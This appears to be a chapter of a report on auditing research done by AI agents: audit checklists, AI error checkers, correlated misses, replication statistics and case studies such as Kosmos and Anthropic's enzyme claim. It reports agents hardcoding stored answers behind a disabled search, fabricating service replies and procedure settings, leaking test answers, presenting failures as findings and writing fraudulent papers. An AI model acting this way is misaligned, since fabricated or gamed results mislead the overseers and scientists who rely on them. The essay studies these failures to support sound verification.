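1. Demand the whole record before reading the report. It should include a dated plan, the raw data, the code, the random seeds, every run (including failed ones) and a trace log from software that the agent cannot edit. Of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, 128 came with inadequate files or records.
2. Compare the runs with the plan. The auditor should draw up the list of planned runs independently, because the agent's own checklist may leave out the same experiments as its schedule. Any missing, extra or altered run needs an explanation in the report.
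3. Search the agent's notes and self-review for serious objections, and check whether the abstract takes them into account. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could refuse a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, though they have not tested this.
4. Open the raw data files and confirm that they contain the data the report describes.
5. Rerun the main result from the raw data on a clean machine, and check which parts of the code actually run.
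6. Rerun the comparison that the main claim depends on, and check that the rival method works properly.
7. Trace the numbers in the abstract and main tables to the runs that produced them, then trace a random sample of the rest.

The fifth step has to do more than reproduce the answer. In one case Fei and colleagues describe, an agent had to search for a good error-correction scheme for a quantum computer. Its program included a real search but left it switched off by default and output a stored answer instead. A rerun would have reproduced that answer exactly. An auditor could expose the problem by changing the input, since a stored answer would stay the same.

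The seventh step requires more than finding the reported number somewhere in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked only for that, they accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most were real results in the wrong place. They wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file, then checks whether slightly different numbers would have matched just as well. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the others turned out to be traceable too. A person should therefore check the uncertified numbers before anyone calls them false.

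The random sample is necessary because a paper's main numbers may be its most reliable ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did about equally well on the integrity questions, which covered only a few numbers per paper, but the program could certify 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's numbers and only 14% of Opus 5.5's. If an auditor traces 29 randomly chosen numbers and finds support for all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 10% of the report's numbers are unsupported.

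The audit is much easier if the system keeps a suitable record from the start. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a research package that preserves failed branches and links every claim to raw outputs. The system can also insert numbers into the report directly from the results files, which would prevent many copying errors.

### What logs cannot show

A log is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. When one of the agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* could not reach an outside service, it made up a reply with a message number and usage statistics. Another invented the settings for a chemical procedure and attributed them to a comparison with the literature. An auditor who read only the agents' own files could mistake either fabrication for real evidence. In the first case, the service's records would have shown that it never received a request.

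Readers also can't tell from a complete log of one run how many other runs there were. An operator could run the whole loop ten times and hand over only the log of the most impressive attempt. To prevent this, someone outside the project has to register each run before it starts.

An auditor also cannot use the log to find hypotheses that the agent never considered. Zhang and Li proved that the log of a sensible analysis cannot establish that the conclusion depended on the data.

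Errors in the physical measurements can leave no trace. If a robot dispenses the wrong volume, the log will still contain the volume the software requested, and every number in the report may match the log.

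## Using a second AI to look for errors

Checking a report against its record is slow, and a closed loop can produce reports faster than people can audit them. An operator can give much of this checking to an AI checker, an AI system that looks for errors in another AI system's work.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested how well ten AI agents check their own work on computer tasks. The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions, and when a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only 49% of the wrong solutions that their checks caught. A separate checker helps only if it catches errors that the first system missed, and two language models may miss the same ones.

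### From 30% to 99%

The strongest evidence for AI checkers comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a project that used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, too many for people to review. To test whether AI could review them, they built a benchmark, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), based on a codebook of the errors that such papers can contain. In the main test, each paper has one known error, and a checker's recall is the share of these errors that it detects.

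The first reasoning models found around 30% of errors. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year, so checking every result in a research loop is now affordable.

A checker that objected to every sentence would have 100% recall, so a checker also needs high precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the alarms of an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% recall has no matching precision figure. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, as most papers by AI agents probably do. The checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

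Recall has been lower in other fields, though with older models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best of 11 systems, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All 11 together found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. When these are missing, a careful reviewer should ask whether the authors reported their results selectively, but no system flagged this.

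Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 test on manuscripts with errors serious enough to need a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and no model's precision exceeded 6.1%. Models have improved greatly since then, but CRED does not show how much better they have become at finding natural errors.

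### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker flags 99% of the wrong results and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 99 wrong results and 45 sound ones, so 69% of its 144 flags are correct. A person who examines only the flagged results has about a seventh as many results to check and misses one wrong result.

The same checker gives less reliable alarms when the loop makes fewer mistakes:

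| Wrong results in 1,000 | Wrong results flagged | Sound results flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 297 | 35 | 89% |
| 100 | 99 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

The loop should therefore not discard every flagged result automatically. The sound results lost this way might not be a random sample. If the checker favors textbook answers over data, as the agents tested by Zhang and Li often did, it will tend to flag the most surprising sound results.

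The loop should also not be allowed to keep revising a result until the checker accepts it. If each revision of a wrong result has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 18%. If the checker's recall is 90%, so that each revision has a 10% chance, this rises to 88%. The danger is the same as when a search exploits a faulty scoring program, and an operator can reduce it by limiting resubmissions.

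A public dispute in November 2026 concerned alleged errors that nobody had properly checked. Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The announcement mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those papers got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism, retractions and chatbot text. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

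Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine some of Claude's claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the metal content of galaxies changes over time. According to Claude, the paper's simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different calibrations. Torrey thought that "match" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so this was not an error. Claude's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written one of the papers that criticise its claim.

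Torrey looked at only a few claims, from papers that were already familiar, so nobody knows how many of the 872 are false. But Handmer should have had experts judge a random sample before calling them errors. If they had judged 100 and upheld 60, for example, readers would have known that roughly 50% to 70% of the list was right.

Precision also depends on the kind of error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave 12 checkers both the altered and the clean copies. For most checkers, fewer than 10% of the alarms on clean copies were clearly false. Alarms about mathematics were much more often false, with rates among the stronger systems of 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models and software did most of the judging, so these figures are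 less certain than expert verdicts would be.

One of the checkers, Skepthical, raised 106 alarms on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% were clearly false. Real papers evidently contain many small faults, so an operator has to decide beforehand which are serious enough to stop the loop. Otherwise the checker will stop it at almost every result.

### Reading, rerunning and measuring again

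What a checker can find depends on what it has access to:

| What the checker does | Errors it can find | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the report | Contradictions, impossible numbers, misquoted sources | The code and the data |
| Reruns the code | Results that the code does not produce, and methods that differ from the description | The recorded data |
| Gathers new data | Faulty measurements and chance findings | Whatever the new measurement shares with the old one |

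A large experiment with AI agents shows how much the second kind of checker adds to the first. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by a team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies were about small language models, so the agents could check every result by running code.

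The agents were good at checking numbers. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total.

AI agents in one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for under four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection from these referees was therefore almost no evidence that a draft was faulty.

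While the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

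A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. It therefore seems sensible to have a checker that uses little compute read the report and list possible objections, and a second checker test each objection by running code.

Running code helped less with interpreting results, since an interpretation can be wrong even when all the numbers are correct. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, although it may only mean there were too few data.

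Zubeldia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, the same instructions with and without tools. The version with tools, Claude Code, could run code and download papers. Skepthical uses models from three companies and makes them carry out certain checks. The table shows the share of planted errors that each found in the astrophysics papers. The last column includes a fourth type of error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text.

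| Checker | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors | Citation errors | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 without tools, one-sentence prompt | 56% | 33% | 9% | 37% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 42% | 19% | 9% | 29% |
| Opus 4.7 without tools, detailed prompt | 79% | 55% | 21% | 53% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 91% | 71% | 27% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 47% | 71% |

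With the detailed prompt, tools helped most on errors that a script could check. When the model had the same tools but only a one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the version without tools. Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, even with the detailed prompt. Skepthical has to read the cited papers, which probably explains why it did better on citation errors. An operator should therefore make the important checks compulsory instead of letting the checker decide whether to run them.

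Tools made almost no difference in the machine-learning papers, where Opus 4.7 found 72% of the errors without them and 73% with them. Those papers contained fewer calculations to check, and the models seemed to know the literature better. The choice of model mattered more than tools in both fields. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors without tools, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

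Several agents can compare a paper with its code more thoroughly than one, but they may also raise more false alarms. In *Dude* (2026), a single GPT-5.4 model found 53% of the known discrepancies in 20 recent papers, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A simple team of agents found 84%, but only 69% of its alarms were correct. The paper's own system, also called Dude, found 82%, and 94% of its alarms were correct, so the extra false alarms are avoidable.

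The third kind of checker would need its own instrument as well as a computer, because any calibration fault in the loop's robot would also affect new measurements made with that robot.

### When both systems miss the same error

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of the errors, and that r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Then

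share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each checker misses 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two checkers each catch 90% of all errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches fewer than half of the errors that the first missed.

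Pairing checkers that work differently can greatly reduce the number of missed errors. Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among six checkers or groups of checkers. For Skepthical and Claude Code with the detailed prompt, the correlation on numerical errors was only 0.04. Given their detection rates, this implies that the pair missed only about 2% of those errors, whereas Claude Code alone missed 9%.

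Litvak's results show that this approach is limited because AI systems tend to miss the same errors. All 11 systems missed the same seven out of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, just as repeating a measurement does not remove its systematic error.

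Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers from many models that are now old, and found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Recent agents also share a tendency to report technical failures as findings. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Agents in the 936-agent study similarly plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.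 A checker with the same tendency could approve both findings. Ordinary software that counts failed runs and stops the analysis if there are too many would catch them. Newer models still need such safeguards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for its employees.

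Checkers can also favour work that resembles their own. According to *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models that reviewed papers gave higher scores to those written by language models, and a manual check of the largest gaps suggested that quality did not explain the difference. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, but that the models still preferred their own output to better human work.

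*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these weaknesses in a test with deliberate fraud. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place, inventing the data and using tricks such as exaggerating improvements, choosing weak methods for comparison and hiding a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers from the text alone. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using the same reviewers' scores for 200 real conference submissions.

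The 2025 preprint reported acceptance rates of up to 82%. In the version published in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues put the maximum at 18%, which is the safer figure to use. In both versions, the reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Reviewers asked specifically to detect fabrication did barely better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the average score stabilizes quickly as the number of reviewers grows. The proof assumes that the reviewers judge independently, and it shows only that their average settles near the score they tend to give. If a fabricated paper impresses all of them, adding reviewers will make the panel's score more consistent but no more accurate. The models in this test are old, and none could run code or ask for the data. But a loop can easily avoid one of the failures by stopping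 to investigate any concern about integrity instead of averaging it into a score.

### What proof checkers have that experiments lack

In mathematics, a checker doesn't have to share the proposer's blind spots. Proof assistants such as Lean require the author to write every definition and step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules of logic. The kernel contains no language model and isn't trained on the literature, so its result doesn't depend on how an AI system found the proof, how persuasive its explanation is or whether every other model would have overlooked the same gap.

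A proof assistant's kernel rejects any formal proof with an invalid step, but proofs in ordinary prose lack this protection. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model about 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Even when a proof is formal, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because the kernel will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

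Experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker because their conclusions go beyond their data. Yeast growth curves can fit several hypotheses, as they did for BCY1, and no rule of logic lists all the alternatives. The premises are also claims about the physical world, such as how much liquid a robot dispensed, which a checker can't confirm by examining symbols.

The diamond study contained both kinds of claim. A proof checker could have verified the agent's proof that L² + 1 measurements are enough, but it could not have detected that somebody had switched on the laboratory lights.

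## Repeating the result in another laboratory

Independent validation means testing a claim with people or systems that do not share the method, materials or assumptions behind it. In the diamond experiment, a second laboratory with its own diamond, microscope and lights could have exposed the drift even if every control had passed, because nobody there would have switched on the lights at 11:48. Such validation is the nearest thing experimental science has to a proof checker, although it is slower and less certain.

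### What the second laboratory has to change

A repeat can expose an error only in something that it changes:

| What the repeat changes | Errors it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Materials | A contaminated reagent or a mislabelled cell line |
| Instrument | A calibration fault or a stray source of light |
| Code | A bug in the analysis or a bad rule for excluding data |
| Model | A false belief that the language model absorbed from the literature |
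| People | An unwritten habit at the bench or a stake in the result |

Few repeats change all five. The A-Lab team, for example, changed only the analysis when it re-analysed its own scans by hand. An AI system that reruns published code changes even less. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a language model to 4,452 published sets of code and data, and the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

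How far back the repeat starts also matters. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams' attempts to reproduce the results of recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they then had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded. A second laboratory that accepts a loop's cleaned data will inherit any mistakes in the cleaning.

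If everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused a disagreement. It may be better to start by sending the second laboratory part of the original sample. If its measurement agrees with the loop's, the original instrument is probably sound, and the second laboratory can then make a new sample from the written recipe.

### Thirty-six measurements in one laboratory or six

Each laboratory has its own systematic error. Suppose these errors vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3, and repeats within a laboratory vary with a standard deviation of 6. If k laboratories each make n measurements, the standard error of the overall average is

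√(3²/k + 6²/(kn))

The following designs all use 36 measurements:

| Design | Between-laboratory part (3²/k) | Within-laboratory part (6²/kn) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 in one laboratory | 9 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 18 in each of two | 4.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Six in each of six | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| One in each of 36 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.1 |

The single laboratory would calculate a standard error of only 1, because its own scatter does not reveal its systematic error.

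The formula assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If half of the between-laboratory variance came from software that all six used, that half would not shrink, and their standard error would be 2.5 instead of 1.6. Six self-driving laboratories with the same control and analysis software could easily have this problem.

### What a repeat does to false findings

A repeat also filters out false findings, and how well it does so depends on the same kind of independence. Let h be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w the power of the test (its chance of detecting a real effect) and f its false-positive rate. Then

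share of positive findings that are true = hw / [hw + (1 − h)f]

Suppose a loop tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will detect 80 of the 100 real effects and report 45 false ones. A second laboratory then repeats all 125 positive findings with the same power. If the repeat is independent, a false finding has a 5% chance of recurring. If both laboratories share the artefact behind some of the false findings, the chance is higher (one half in the last row of the table).

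| Stage | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After an independent repeat | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| After a repeat with a shared artefact | 64 | 22.5 | 74% |

The independent laboratory confirms 53% of the findings, and the laboratory with the shared artefact confirms 69%. A high success rate can therefore be a sign of a shared artefact, so when a result replicates, an operator should ask what the two experiments had in common.

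A failed repeat does not prove that a finding is false either. In the independent case, 16 true findings fail along with about 43 false ones, so 27% of the findings that fail are true.

The share of positive findings that are true also depends heavily on h, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A loop that generates thousands of speculative ideas might be right about only 1% of them. Only 14% of its positive findings would then be true. Among those confirmed by an independent repeat, 72% would be true, so an important claim would need a further repeat.

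### How often published findings replicate

The 36% replication rate that Chauhan used for psychology comes from the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists who in 2015 published repeats of 100 studies from three journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, and enough participants for an average statistical power of about 92%. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were about half as large on average.

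Biomedical results have replicated no better. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and by 2021 had finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough in print to design a repeat without asking the original researchers, a problem that a self-driving laboratory's logs should reduce. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. More than 50 research groups in the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated experiments from Brazilian laboratories and in 2025 reported success rates between 15% and 45%, depending on the criterion for success.

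The largest recent result comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeats of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed the plan for each repeat in advance. The repeats produced a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. For another 8.8% of the claims, they produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. If there were no effects, chance would produce such reversals for about 2.5% of claims, so some of them probably reflect real differences between the studies.

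The half of the SCORE claims that failed to replicate are not necessarily false. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. The typical repeat had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, but a study with that much power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The replication rate also varied from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations to test such methods and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded.

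A second laboratory should therefore plan for a smaller effect than the loop's estimate. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 120 participants, and detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780. A laboratory that recruited only 120 would miss the 0.10 correlation four times out of five.

### Who does the repeating

In 2012, Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty compared replications by the original researchers with replications by others, using a sample from 100 psychology journals. About 92% succeeded when the two papers shared an author, and about 65% when they didn't. Both figures are probably too high, because journals prefer to publish successes. The gap may exist because the original researchers carried artefacts into the second study, were more skilled at the procedure, or were more reluctant to publish a failure. Whatever the reason, a successful replication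 by the same team is weaker evidence than one by other researchers.

The success rate also fell when the conditions changed in the robot Eve's tests of cancer-biology claims. Katherine Roper, Ross King and colleagues reported in 2022 that their software had searched 12,260 papers for statements about how drugs change gene activity in breast cancer. They selected 74 for Eve to test. Of these, 43 (58%) were repeatable, but only 22 (30%) also held up when the experimental team or the cells changed.

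Some of that drop may reflect real biological differences, since a drug can affect one kind of cancer cell and not another. Both teams also used the same robot, Eve, so the experiment could not reveal a fault in the robot. Still, using Eve to decide which claims deserve a fully independent test is much cheaper than having people repeat all 74 by hand.

### Three hypotheses from Kosmos

Outside tests of AI scientists' findings are still rare. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked three hypotheses about radiation biology from Kosmos, an AI scientist that searches the literature and analyses data. The study used new code and compared each hypothesis with a null model, a simulation of how well randomly chosen genes would perform on the same data. If random genes predict an outcome as well as the ones Kosmos chose, then Kosmos's genes have no special predictive value.

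| Kosmos's hypothesis | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict by Nusrat and Nusrat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through the p53 gene | Correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
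| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Ranked patients correctly 61.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50% | 1.7% | Uncertain |

OGT and CDO1 were two parts of one hypothesis. The verdict on the signature is uncertain because 37% of random signatures had an effect at least as large. Many gene sets predict how a cancer will progress simply because they track how fast its cells divide.

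The verdict on the first hypothesis is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in 12. Such data could hardly have supported the hypothesis, so Kosmos was wrong to present them as a discovery, and their failure to support it is weak evidence against it.

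The verdict on CDO1 is too favourable. With 16 cell lines, about 25 in every 10,000 genes would reach a correlation of 0.70 by chance, and 39 of the 10,000 random genes did. Kosmos had proposed CDO1 after analysing the same data, so it may have found a gene that reached this correlation by chance.

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets and that new data or laboratory experiments would be a better test. In their audit, different people analyzed the same measurements with different code, which was enough to show that two of the claims had little support. Confirming the CDO1 finding would require a new set of cell lines.

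### Drugs, mechanisms and proteins

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists. The best of these tests took place outside the company that built the AI. In 2025 Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses, for ways to treat liver scarring. The AI suggested three types of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, while two drugs that Peltz had chosen did not. This is a fair test of whether the suggestions were useful, but it involved a few drugs, one laboratory and no patients.

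Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a randomised trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. A trial in patients is about as independent of the design software as a test can be. However, the company sponsored the trial, fewer than 20 patients received the highest dose, and the main aim was to check safety.

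Protein design is easier to test because the measurement is quick and the prediction is definite. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed binders for 15 targets and that more than 20% of the designs worked, though success rates ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that the typical success rate in the field is 10% to 15%.

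The firms' instruments had no connection with Claude, so an error in the models' reasoning could not make a useless protein bind. Anthropic still chose the targets and reported the results, and most of the targets were common benchmarks that other groups had studied extensively. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would do on an unfamiliar target.

An unpublished result can also test an AI's hypothesis. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from various phages (viruses that infect bacteria). Before publishing, they asked the AI co-scientist how this spread happens, and its top suggestion was the same mechanism. The experiments came first, so the AI could not have influenced them. But the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team described how the DNA uses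 phage tails, so it had less to work out than the match suggests.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

A similar question about prior knowledge arose in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a new biology laboratory and its first finding. Claude had found an unusual arrangement of DNA in phages, in which the gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) sits beside a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers adapted for gene editing.

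Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how agents running on Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. They filed 19 reports for people to read. The finding came from an agent that noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

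Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory tests and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* also contained these RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. These data are useful support because they do not depend on Anthropic's laboratory. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage.

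No outside laboratory has reported repeating the experiments. All six people who wrote the technical report work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but reading a report does not test its measurements. Anthropic says it built a single team to do everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. This may speed up the work, but it puts the people who test Claude's ideas on the team that trains it.

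Since then, the dispute has been mainly about novelty. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Bot Mutiny identifies him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system and had not trained Claude on users' conversations. No public evidence establishes how Claude came to notice the pattern.

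Mestre's objection weakens the claim of discovery but supports the claim that the repeats are there, since a second group seems to have seen them first. Other biologists can check the DNA for themselves, whether or not anyone told Claude where to look. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a biologist who wrote that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. Finding out what the enzyme does is harder, and a second laboratory would help most with that.

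### Agents trained to replicate papers

For computational research, an AI agent can act as the second laboratory. It reads a paper, writes its own code and checks whether the result comes out the same, which is a more independent test than rerunning the authors' code. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to do this. They built a set of 310 tasks, Replica, from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. Each task works as follows:

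1. Software removes one results figure from the paper.
2. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor. If the experiment is too large, it has to design a faithful smaller version.
3. The agent writes and runs the code and produces its own version of the figure.
4. An AI judge, GPT-5.5 with coding tools, compares the two figures, inspects the code and the agent's log, and scores the work from 0 to 1 on five criteria.

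The criteria are how closely the figure matches the original, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it acted honestly.

Faraday is a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) that directs GPT-5.5 to write its code. After training on 242 of the tasks, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from a different field. On average it beat Claude by 6% and GPT-5.5 by 8%. Faraday was also more likely to implement the mechanism a paper describes instead of writing the expected output into the code. Newer models have since overtaken both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the result suggests that training can improve how an agent designs experiments, not only how it programs.

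The evidence for Faraday's lead comes mostly from the AI judge. Twenty researchers with doctoral training supplied 117 rankings of the agents' attempts, and they also preferred Faraday in cases where the judge had favored it. GPT-5.5 served as the judge, wrote Faraday's code and was also one of the rival agents, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both the work and the judging.

A more serious problem with using such an agent to test new claims is that two of the five criteria reward agreement with the paper. If a paper's claim is false, an agent that runs the experiment properly and gets a different result could lose marks on both, while one that finds a way to reproduce the published figure would gain them. The judge's criteria for honesty and sound experiments work against this, and with well-known papers a mismatch usually means the agent made a mistake. But an agent trained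 this way could develop confirmation bias by learning that successful replication is the expected answer.

Falck and colleagues measured how well Faraday replicates papers, but they did not measure how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. An operator who wants to use a replication agent as a check should first test it on a mix of sound papers and papers with a planted false result, and count how many of the false results the agent reports as replicated.

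## Review by people kept outside the loop

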